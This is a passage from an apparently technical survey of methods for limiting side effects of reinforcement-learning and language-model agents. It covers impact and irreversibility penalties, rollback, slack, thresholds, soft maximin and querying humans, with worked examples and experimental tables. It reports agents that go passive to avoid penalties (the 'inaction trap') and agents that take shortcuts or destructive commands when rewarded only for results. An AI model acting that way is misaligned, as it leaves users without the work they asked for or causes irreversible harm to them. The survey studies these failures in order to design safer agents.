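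If a designer lowers the weight from the top of this table, the agent does nothing at 1.5. At 1, it does 29% of its task and destroys most of the yellow patterns. None of the tested weights produces a useful agent that leaves both colors alone. The starting-state baseline causes this problem, so a finer search for the weight probably wouldn't fix it. In the creation task on similar boards, yellow damage stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27 and the agent did only 3% of its task.

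The penalty performed worst on the task where the agent only had to reach an exit. Without the penalty, the agent reached it 64% of the time. A weight of 0.1 cut this to 6.7%, and a weight of 0.2 cut it to 3.4%. Green damage rose from 0.62 without the penalty to 0.65 and 0.75 at those weights. A weight below 0.1 might have done less harm. These agents also had no memory and often got stuck in loops even without a penalty.

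SafeLife's agents are weak learners, and Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the damage to mistakes that better agents would make less often. Without a penalty, side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to focus on their goals, but after that the agents got better at the task without getting any safer. This fits the argument that an agent indifferent to side effects will cause them whenever doing so saves time, although two million training steps in a grid can't show how far the pattern extends.

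Their training method also differs from the standard procedure: they started with a low penalty and slowly raised it to its final value. This lets the agent explore before the penalty becomes heavy. In a simulator, the damage it does while learning is harmless. An agent that learns in the real world can do real damage, so the safest starting weight may also be one at which it learns very little.

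### Charging for irreversible steps or undoing them

An agent can also learn from its own experience which actions are reversible, and designers can use what it learns to penalize irreversible actions or block them. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried both in 2021. Their exploring agent loses reward for actions that look irreversible, while their controlling agent refuses to take them. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) explains that both agents rely on precedence, roughly how often one state comes after another in the agent's recorded runs. If a broken vase always comes after an intact one, the precedence is close to 1. Two spots in a hallway come in either order about equally often, so their precedence is close to 0.5.

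Sorstkins and colleagues object that both agents use one global threshold to decide what counts as too irreversible. They call this a blunt control that designers have to retune for each environment. They also point out that the estimate of irreversibility comes from the agent's own runs over a fixed period, so it may mislabel actions the agent rarely tries or changes that take a long time to reverse.

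The threshold matters more for an absolute ban than for a weighted penalty. A parcel is always undelivered before it is delivered, so delivering one gets as high an irreversibility score as breaking a vase. A ban on actions that score above 0.9 would stop the robot from delivering parcels. With a weighted penalty, the robot can still deliver them if the reward is large enough.

#### A penalty that backfired

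The method of Sorstkins and colleagues replaces precedence with a simpler estimate, Φ. After each action, the program checks whether the agent comes back to the state it just left within *K* steps. Φ is a running average of the answers for that state and action, with 1 for a return and 0 for none. The agent's reward for the step becomes

*r* − λ(1 − Φ),

so an action the agent never undoes costs it λ points, and one it always undoes costs nothing extra.

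They add a second mechanism, called rollback. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the simulator puts the agent back in its previous state. They tested both mechanisms on two standard toy problems. In the first, an agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start. In the second, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. Each version ran for 100,000 episodes.

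| Version | Cliff: average return | Falls per episode | Taxi: average return | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Penalty only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The penalty made the agent slightly worse than one with no protection at all, on both reward and safety. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to resets and moves that leave the agent where it was, which distort the estimate. The definition of Φ may also contribute, because Φ records whether the agent does go back, whereas the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues depends on whether it *could* go back. An agent that walks straight to its goal never retraces its steps, so the penalty treats its whole route as irreversible. With λ = 0.6, the value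 used in the cliff problem, the agent loses up to 1.6 points instead of 1 for each of those steps, but only 1 for each step it spends pacing back and forth.

The estimate can also miss the danger it is supposed to detect. The cliff begins right next to the starting square, and a fall from there returns the agent to that square, so Φ is unlikely to rate the fall as harder to undo than an ordinary step.

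So the experiment is weak evidence against penalizing irreversible actions in general, but it does show that a plausible estimate of reversibility can be worse than none. The cliff agent did best when it started by treating most moves as irreversible, and the taxi agent did best when it started by treating most as reversible.

#### What rollback achieved

Rollback looks far better in the table, but it works differently from a ban on irreversible actions. The rollback-only agent doesn't use Φ. Its trigger compares an action's outcome with a cutoff of three times the agent's current estimate of that action's value. If every estimate starts at −1, the cutoff starts at −3. An ordinary step has an outcome of about −2, so it stands, but a fall has an outcome of about −101, so the simulator undoes it.

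The cutoff moves as the agent learns. With the learning rate in the experiment, four falls from the same square would lower the estimate for that move to about −35 and the cutoff to about −106. The filter would then allow a fifth fall, because it responds more to surprise than to harm, although the agent would rarely choose the move by that point.

Judging by the published averages, much of the improvement seems to come from the scoring. The ordinary cliff agent took 181.06 steps at 1 point each and had 2.209 falls at a further 99 points each, for a total loss of 399.8 points, which matches the table. The same calculation for the full method gives about 183.3, but the table has 179.8. The difference of about 3.4 equals the average number of rollbacks, so the agent apparently lost no points for a step that the simulator undid. The taxi figures fit this pattern, since the full method used 111.5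 rollbacks per episode, about as many as the ordinary agent's 110.2 illegal actions. The taxi agent seems to have kept attempting illegal moves at much the same rate, while rollback cancelled them.

That can still be valuable if something can cancel the moves. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback needs a safe previous state to return to, which real systems often lack. A deletion isn't irreversible if the agent can restore the file from a backup, and no rollback can unsend a message. The researchers also acknowledge that results from small grids may not carry over to agents that use neural networks. Even in these grids the agents were still unskilled, taking about 180 steps to cross a grid that can be crossed in 13.

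### Penalties for language-model agents

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested a penalty on agents built from language models, which act by calling tools or typing commands. They had in mind agents that make real phone calls for people, which can't be undone. Such an agent might resolve a billing dispute but phone outside business hours or call someone who has asked it not to. If its developers reward only the result, the reward does not discourage these calls.

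The method keeps the reward for the result and adds a second score for individual actions. A program with fixed rules checks each action against the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the agent loses λ. If the action does something a rule requires, such as checking a precondition, the agent gains β.

The second score also helps with a weakness in a common training method, in which developers run the agent several times on the same task and reward each attempt by how far it beats the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing. But some failed attempts will have broken rules and others won't, so the penalty still gives them different scores.

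In this kind of training, the effective penalty for a violation depends on the group of attempts as well as on λ. Li and Shi normalize the two scores separately before combining them. If they do this in the usual way, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then doubling both λ and β changes nothing. The effective penalty also depends on how common violations are. Suppose there are eight attempts, each with at most one violation, and no credits. If four attempts break a rule, each of those four scores −1 after normalizing. If only one does, it scores about −2.6. If all eight do, they all score zero and the penalty has no effect.

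#### Fewer violations, and the inaction trap

Li and Shi first tested agents on invented system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents trained only on results solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty and credit cut violations almost to zero while task success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

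They then used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system, and penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Result and penalty | Result only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

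Violations fell by a factor of five to six, and not because the agent became passive. It went from almost one violation per productive action to about one per 20 productive actions. The difference in task success was smaller than the variation between runs.

When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, with no reward for results, task success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The same inaction appears at the highest penalty weights, where the penalty outweighs the task reward. They warn that the trap can also develop during ordinary training. While every attempt at a hard task fails, the penalty may be the only part of the score that differs between attempts, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting.

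They draw four rules for designers from these results:

1. *Penalize particular actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.* An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. *Keep the reward for results as the main reason to act.* The penalty should affect only how the agent goes about the task.
3. *Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action.* Without the credit, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
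4. *Make sure the agent can find the right action and can't fake it.* The researchers showed the agent a few examples of compliant behavior first, since a credit can't reinforce something it never tries.

In support of the last rule, they describe a task in which an agent has to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions. No method that relied on rewards alone ever succeeded, since a penalty can discourage the wrong action without the agent ever discovering the right one. A single demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task perfectly.

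#### How far the results reach

Li and Shi acknowledge that their strongest result on a realistic benchmark comes from agents that almost always fail, and that they chose the penalized actions by hand. They expect the benefit to persist in more capable agents but haven't tested this.

Li and Shi chose outcome-neutral rules, meaning that breaking one doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. By the marginal-ratio rule, any positive weight is enough to deter a violation that gains the agent nothing. Deterrence is harder when a violation helps the agent, and more capable agents will probably find more violations that do. They remark that shortcuts often raise apparent success in real deployments. Li and Shi's experiments show that an agent can learn to drop bad habits with little loss in performance, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would avoid a violation that helped it.

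A rate of 0.66 violations per episode is still high for an irreversible action. The rule-checking program checks each action based on the action and the situation before it, so it has enough information to block a destructive command instead of penalizing it.

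## Designs that combine a limit with a price

A rule-checking program could block the few commands that nobody can undo and penalize all other violations. Other designs combine limits and penalties more closely by limiting one quantity while the agent optimizes another, so someone has to decide which quantity to limit and how large the limit should be.

### The task first, with an allowed loss

One design limits how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), the agent first finds the best result it could achieve if it ignored side effects. The *slack*, written δ, is the largest loss from that result the agent may accept. Among the policies within the slack, the agent chooses the one with the lowest penalty for side effects.

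Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* gives an example in which the best policy costs 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may choose any policy that costs at most 15.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the journal version of the work, includes a driving task in which each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose the fastest trip takes ten moves and crosses six puddles, two of them next to pedestrians. At full speed, the trip has a cost of 10 and a penalty of 40. With a slack of 5, the car slows down for both pedestrians and for three of the other puddles, which raises the cost to 15 and lowers the penalty to 5. It still drives fast through the last puddle, although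 slowing down there would add only 1 to the cost.

A weighted penalty limits how much the car gives up for each puddle, whereas the slack limits how much it gives up in total. The car would slow down for all six puddles if the weight λ were above 0.2, and only for the pedestrians if λ were between 0.1 and 0.2. On a trip with sixty puddles, a car with a weight of 0.3 would slow down sixty times, while a car with a slack of 5 would slow down five times.

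Slack reverses the priority of a ban. With slack, the agent avoids harm as well as it can without giving up more than δ on the task, whereas under a ban it does the task as well as it can without causing the forbidden harm. The delivery robot's best plan is the shortcut, which earns 8 points and breaks the vase, so its choices are as follows.

| Slack | Robot's choice | Reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
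| Below 1 | Shortcut | 8 | 5 |
| From 1 to just under 2 | Squeeze | 7 | 4 |
| From 2 to just under 8 | Detour | 6 | 1 |
| 8 or more | Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The robot can choose the squeeze, which it never does under a weighted penalty. But a slack of 2 protects the vase only while the detour is open. If building work closes both the detour and the gap beside the papers, the shortcut is the only plan within 2 points of the best, so the robot takes it.

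Slack also gives little protection against errors in the reward, because the agent measures the allowed loss from the highest-scoring plan. If a mistake makes the shortcut worth 80 points, a robot with a slack of 2 must earn at least 78, so it breaks the vase. It could take the detour only if the slack were at least 74.

Saisubramanian and colleagues propose the method only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. They argue that if avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt on the rug.

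#### Who sets the slack

The user usually sets it, but the agent can calculate the smallest slack that would avoid side effects altogether:

1. Find the best result on the task.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and find the best result again.
3. Take the difference between the two results as the slack.
4. If the agent can't do the task without the removed actions, report an infinite slack.

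The second step imposes a ban, so the calculation shows how much task performance is lost under a ban, measured in the task's own units. For the six puddles, the loss is 6. A user who finds that reasonable can set the slack to 6 and get the same behavior as under a ban, while a user who finds it too large can choose a smaller slack and accept some splashing. The calculation requires a complete list of the actions that cause side effects, which the agent has to learn first.

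Users don't have to compare a puddle with a minute of driving, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent will use all of its slack for even a tiny reduction in side effects. In their example, a slack of half the best result avoids every side effect, while a slack of a quarter leaves a penalty of 3. Many users would prefer the smaller slack, but the algorithm doesn't search for it.

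Applying the slack to individual actions creates another difficulty. In the planning method they use, an action is acceptable if it loses no more than

η = (1 − γ)δ

compared with the best action in the same state. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a slack of 5, η is 0.25. This guarantees that the total stays within the slack, because losing 0.25 at every step forever adds up to 0.25/0.05 = 5. But the agent then has to refuse a single turn that adds 1 to the cost of the trip, although that would use only a fifth of the slack. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, say that slacks small enough to carry the guarantee are generally too tight to reflect what users want. Planners can ignore the bound, and the result may still be useful, but they lose the guarantee.

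#### How well slack worked

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on the driving task and a box-pushing task, both on 15 × 15 grids. The agents didn't know which actions caused side effects, so they had to learn the penalties from feedback or by exploring. Correcting the agent whenever it did something unacceptable required the least feedback. Side effects also fell substantially after 500 approvals or rejections of randomly chosen actions. Demonstrations were less reliable, because they gave the agent no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

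When the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, side effects tended to fall and the task's cost changed only slightly. The minimum was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. For box-pushing problems where no route avoided the rug, they set the slack to 15% by hand.

They also compared slack with a weighted penalty. With a learned model of side effects, the weighted agent did poorly no matter how much feedback it received. With a perfect model it did much better, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. They tried only weights between 0.1 and 0.9 because they gave the task priority, so a larger weight might have worked.

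A survey reported by Saisubramanian suggests that people are generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance in return for fewer side effects. It received 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall and 183 about an autonomous car that drives fast over potholes or brakes sharply. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were more positive about the car, since human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps. None of these side effects destroys anything irreplaceable, so the answers may not apply to the loss of a family's photographs.

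Where no policy avoids a side effect, a person can change the surroundings instead. In a second method from the journal paper, the agent shows a person some sample runs. If the side effects exceed the person's tolerance, the person picks the modification with the highest value of

(reduction in penalty) − (cost of the modification).

Suppose laying a protective sheet over the rug costs 3, moving the rug costs 8, and either one prevents a penalty of 10. The person lays the sheet. The design adds two limits to this price. The person stops making changes once side effects fall within the tolerance, and the agent rejects any change that would push its own loss beyond its slack.

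### Enough safety, then reward

*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* can put safety first without demanding as much of it as possible. Designers rank the objectives and set a threshold τ for each one except the last. The agent compares plans on the first objective using

min(τ, *v*),

where *v* is the plan's value on that objective. Any two plans that reach the threshold therefore tie, and the agent moves on to the next objective. As *gTLO* (2022) puts it formally, the threshold of the last objective is infinite, so the agent always wants more of it.

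If the delivery robot's safety value is minus the impact and the threshold is −4, then staying put, the detour and the squeeze all score −4, and the shortcut scores −5. The robot rejects the shortcut and picks the squeeze, which has the highest reward of the remaining three options. It would still pick the squeeze if the shortcut were mistakenly given a reward of 80.

An impact budget of 4 leads to the same choice, but the two rules differ when every plan exceeds the limit. If the robot can choose only between impacts of 5 and 9, neither plan fits the budget. The thresholded rule still picks the plan with an impact of 5, because when neither plan reaches −4, the robot compares −5 with −9. With several thresholds, the agent meets as many as it can in order of importance. Tercan and Prabhu note that designers could find such a policy by solving a series of ordinary constrained problems, adding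 one threshold at a time until no policy meets them all.

Thresholds can also apply to the task, but a task threshold leaves ample room to avoid side effects when the task is easy and gives almost no protection against them when it is hard. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a traveller who sets a threshold ("I need to get there in 30 minutes") with one who allows a slack, accepting a journey 20% slower than the fastest possible. On a clear day when the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the threshold leaves 10 minutes for avoiding side effects and the slack leaves 4. In heavy traffic, when the fastest route takes 40 minutes, no route meets the threshold, so an agent that puts the task first drives as fast as it can and considers side effects only to break ties. The slack would still leave it 8 minutes.

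#### Learning to respect a threshold

Agents that learn by trial and error have to estimate the value of each action, which is harder than choosing among four listed plans. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of choosing actions based on ranked objectives and compared them with an ordinary single-reward learner. As in the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a hidden score measured how well the agent did what the designers wanted.

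Their measure of impact is potential-based, so the agent's safety reward at each step is the change in a score of the surroundings. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. An agent that moves a box and puts it back therefore loses no safety reward overall.

They found a previously unreported problem with how these selection rules interact with noisy value estimates. A likely reason is that a small error near the threshold can change whether a plan is allowed. Suppose the squeeze has a true safety value of −4 and the robot estimates −4.01. With a threshold of −4, the robot rejects the squeeze, while under a weighted penalty the same error would change the plan's score by only 0.01λ. An error in the other direction can make an unsafe plan look acceptable, and the robot then judges it by its reward alone.

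Agents can also misapply a threshold that covers a whole run. The usual method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, considers only future impact. Suppose the robot has a limit of 4 for a trip and has already caused 3 units of impact. At the next junction it compares the impact of the remaining route with the full limit of 4, so it may cause 4 more and end the trip at 7. Tercan and Prabhu credit an earlier paper by Vamplew and colleagues with discovering this failure. To avoid it, the agent would also have to track past impact.

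Tercan and Prabhu identify another failure. An agent in a maze must reach a goal and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles on the way. It earns reward only at the goal, and later rewards are discounted. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the threshold is 1, only the final step onto the goal meets it, so until then the agent takes the fastest route, straight across any bad tiles. If the threshold is 0.7, and the agent clips its estimates only when choosing an action, it hurries until it is three steps away. Walking into a wall there still has a value of about 0.73, because the estimate is calculated as if the agent will head for the goal afterwards. The value is the same each time, so the agent can keep walking into the wall and never arrive. Without discounting, the agent can wait anywhere, since the goal is worth 1 no matter when it arrives.

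Their remedy is to adjust the agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Each adjustment improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction that shouldn't harm the objectives ranked above it. The method keeps an extra angle, Δ, between the chosen direction and the one that would leave those higher-ranked objectives level, because on a curved surface even a small step in the level direction can lower them.

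The method worked only some of the time. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles had priority, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In a maze where reaching the goal had priority, 4 of 10 did. In a test with six objectives, the method found the desired outcome only with a suitable Δ, and thresholded Q-learning didn't find it at all. Designers who avoid choosing a penalty weight may therefore have to tune Δ instead, and a failed training run could produce a policy that doesn't meet the safety level they specified.

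#### A tolerance hidden in strict priority

Even when safety has strict priority, with no threshold, an agent that learns needs a small tolerance in comparing actions. Two equally safe actions will rarely have exactly equal safety estimates, so an agent that required exact ties would almost never get to consider its task. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent treat actions as tied when their estimates differ by less than a tolerance.

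They prove that the agent learns the correct strict-priority policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that difference in advance. For any tolerance *t*, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most

*t*/(1 − γ).

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 1. If the first objective counts broken vases, the agent might cause up to one extra broken vase, in discounted terms, to do better on its task. The tolerance is a form of slack, although the designers may have chosen it only to make learning work.

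In return, designers don't have to know what level of safety is achievable. A 1% cap on risk is impossible to meet if the safest policy has a 2% risk, and needlessly loose if a policy with no risk exists. Skalse and colleagues' agent looks for the safest policy, but they guarantee nothing about its behavior while it is learning.

### A smooth curve in place of a threshold

Designers can avoid the sharp edge by making harm count more steeply as it grows. In *maximin*, an agent looks only at its worst-scoring objective. A *soft* maximin gives most of the weight to bad scores but still counts good ones. One version transforms each score *x* with

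*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) when *x* is above 0, and 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise,

and adds up the results. For the delivery robot, with impact as a negative score, the sums are as follows.

| Plan | From reward | From impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 1.95 | −1.72 | 0.23 |
| Squeeze | 2.08 | −53.60 | −51.52 |
| Shortcut | 2.20 | −147.41 | −145.22 |

The robot takes the detour, and would still take it if an error made the shortcut worth 80 points, because the error would add only about 2 to the shortcut's total. The shortcut would have to be worth about 10⁶⁴ points to beat the detour. For ordinary rewards, the curve works like a ban on breaking the vase, although each extra unit of impact still adds a finite penalty.

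Designers don't have to choose a threshold or a penalty weight, but they now set how heavily impact is penalized when they choose its units, perhaps without noticing. If they count impact in tenths of a unit, the detour's impact becomes 10, its total falls to about −22,000, and the robot stays put. If they count in hundreds of units, the detour's impact becomes 0.01, all the penalties nearly vanish, and the robot takes the shortcut.

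### Asking before an irreversible step

An agent that doesn't know whether a change is acceptable can ask a person. The ban then holds unless the person lifts it, but asking takes up the person's time, and the agent has to decide when a question is worth asking.

Suppose the robot can gain 8 points by driving over a sheet of paper. With probability *p* the paper is a child's drawing worth 50 points, and otherwise it is rubbish. Asking the owner costs *c* points. The robot's three options have these expected values:

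- leave the paper alone: 0
- drive over it without asking: 8 − 50*p*
- ask, and drive over it only if the owner agrees: 8(1 − *p*) − *c*

The robot does better to ask than to drive on when *c*, the number of points it loses by asking, is below 42*p*, where *p* is the chance that the paper is a drawing. If it loses 1 point by asking, it asks when that chance is between about 2.4% and 87.5%. Below that range it drives over the paper, and above it the robot leaves the paper alone because the owner will probably refuse. If it loses 0.1 points, the lower limit falls to about 0.24%. If it loses more than about 6.7 points, it never asks.

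The amount of reward the agent loses by asking therefore determines how much risk it takes without permission, just as the size of a penalty does. If it lost nothing by asking, that risk would disappear, but the owner would have to answer a question about every scrap of paper and might start approving requests without checking them.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids this calculation by letting the agent change only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot starts with the best plan that has no side effects, then asks whether it may change some of the other features.

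When the agent can't ask about everything, it chooses its questions by *minimax regret*, which means keeping the most it could miss out on as small as possible. Suppose the permitted route earns 2 points, crossing the carpet would earn 10, and moving a box would earn 7, but the agent may ask about only the carpet or the box.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to move the box. The robot earns 2 instead of 7, a regret of 5.
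- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to cross the carpet. The robot earns 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8.

The agent therefore asks the owner about the carpet. It uses reward only to choose which question to ask, so it can't make a change the owner hasn't allowed, however many points the change would earn. It also doesn't need to estimate how likely the owner is to agree.

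A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), considers an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent asks as few questions as possible, on average, to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the agent stops working if there is no safe plan, which makes the approach unsuitable when people want the task done with as little unavoidable harm as possible. That objection seems fair when the harm is a dirty rug, but if the only remaining plans destroy a customer archive, the owner may want the agent to stop.

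#### Asking for help afterwards

An agent can also ask for help after something has gone wrong. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots that can get stuck, for instance by knocking an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so these states are irreversible only for the robot. Their method, PAINT, combines a penalty with requests for help.

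The penalty replaces the task reward with a constant, *R*_min − ε, whenever the robot is in an irreversible state. *R*_min is the lowest reward the task ever gives and ε is a small positive number. A robot that can't recover gets this reward at every later step, so being stuck has a value of

(*R*_min − ε)/(1 − γ).

If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the value of being stuck is −10, while a robot that avoids getting stuck can't do worse than 0. Xie and colleagues assume that the best way of doing the task involves no irreversible states, so the penalty never blocks useful work. That assumption fails for tasks such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

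The robot has to learn which states are irreversible from a person's labels. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the person can find where a run became irreversible by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 200,000 steps needs only about 18 labels. The robot learns from these labels to estimate the chance that its current state is reversible, and it asks for help when that estimate falls below 0.5.

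On two object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 interventions, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps, far fewer than the other methods that could request help. In a maze, people supplied about 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states, while competing methods needed a label for every state.

The robot asks for help once it believes it is already stuck, which is too late if it has broken a vase or deleted an archive. It may then take random actions until help arrives to learn more about irreversible states, which is harmless in a simulator. For an agent that deletes files, designers would need to apply the estimate to the predicted result of an action before the agent carries it out. They would also need to reconsider the cutoff of 0.5, because an agent that asks only when a loss is more likely than not would go ahead despite a 40% chance of losing the last copy.
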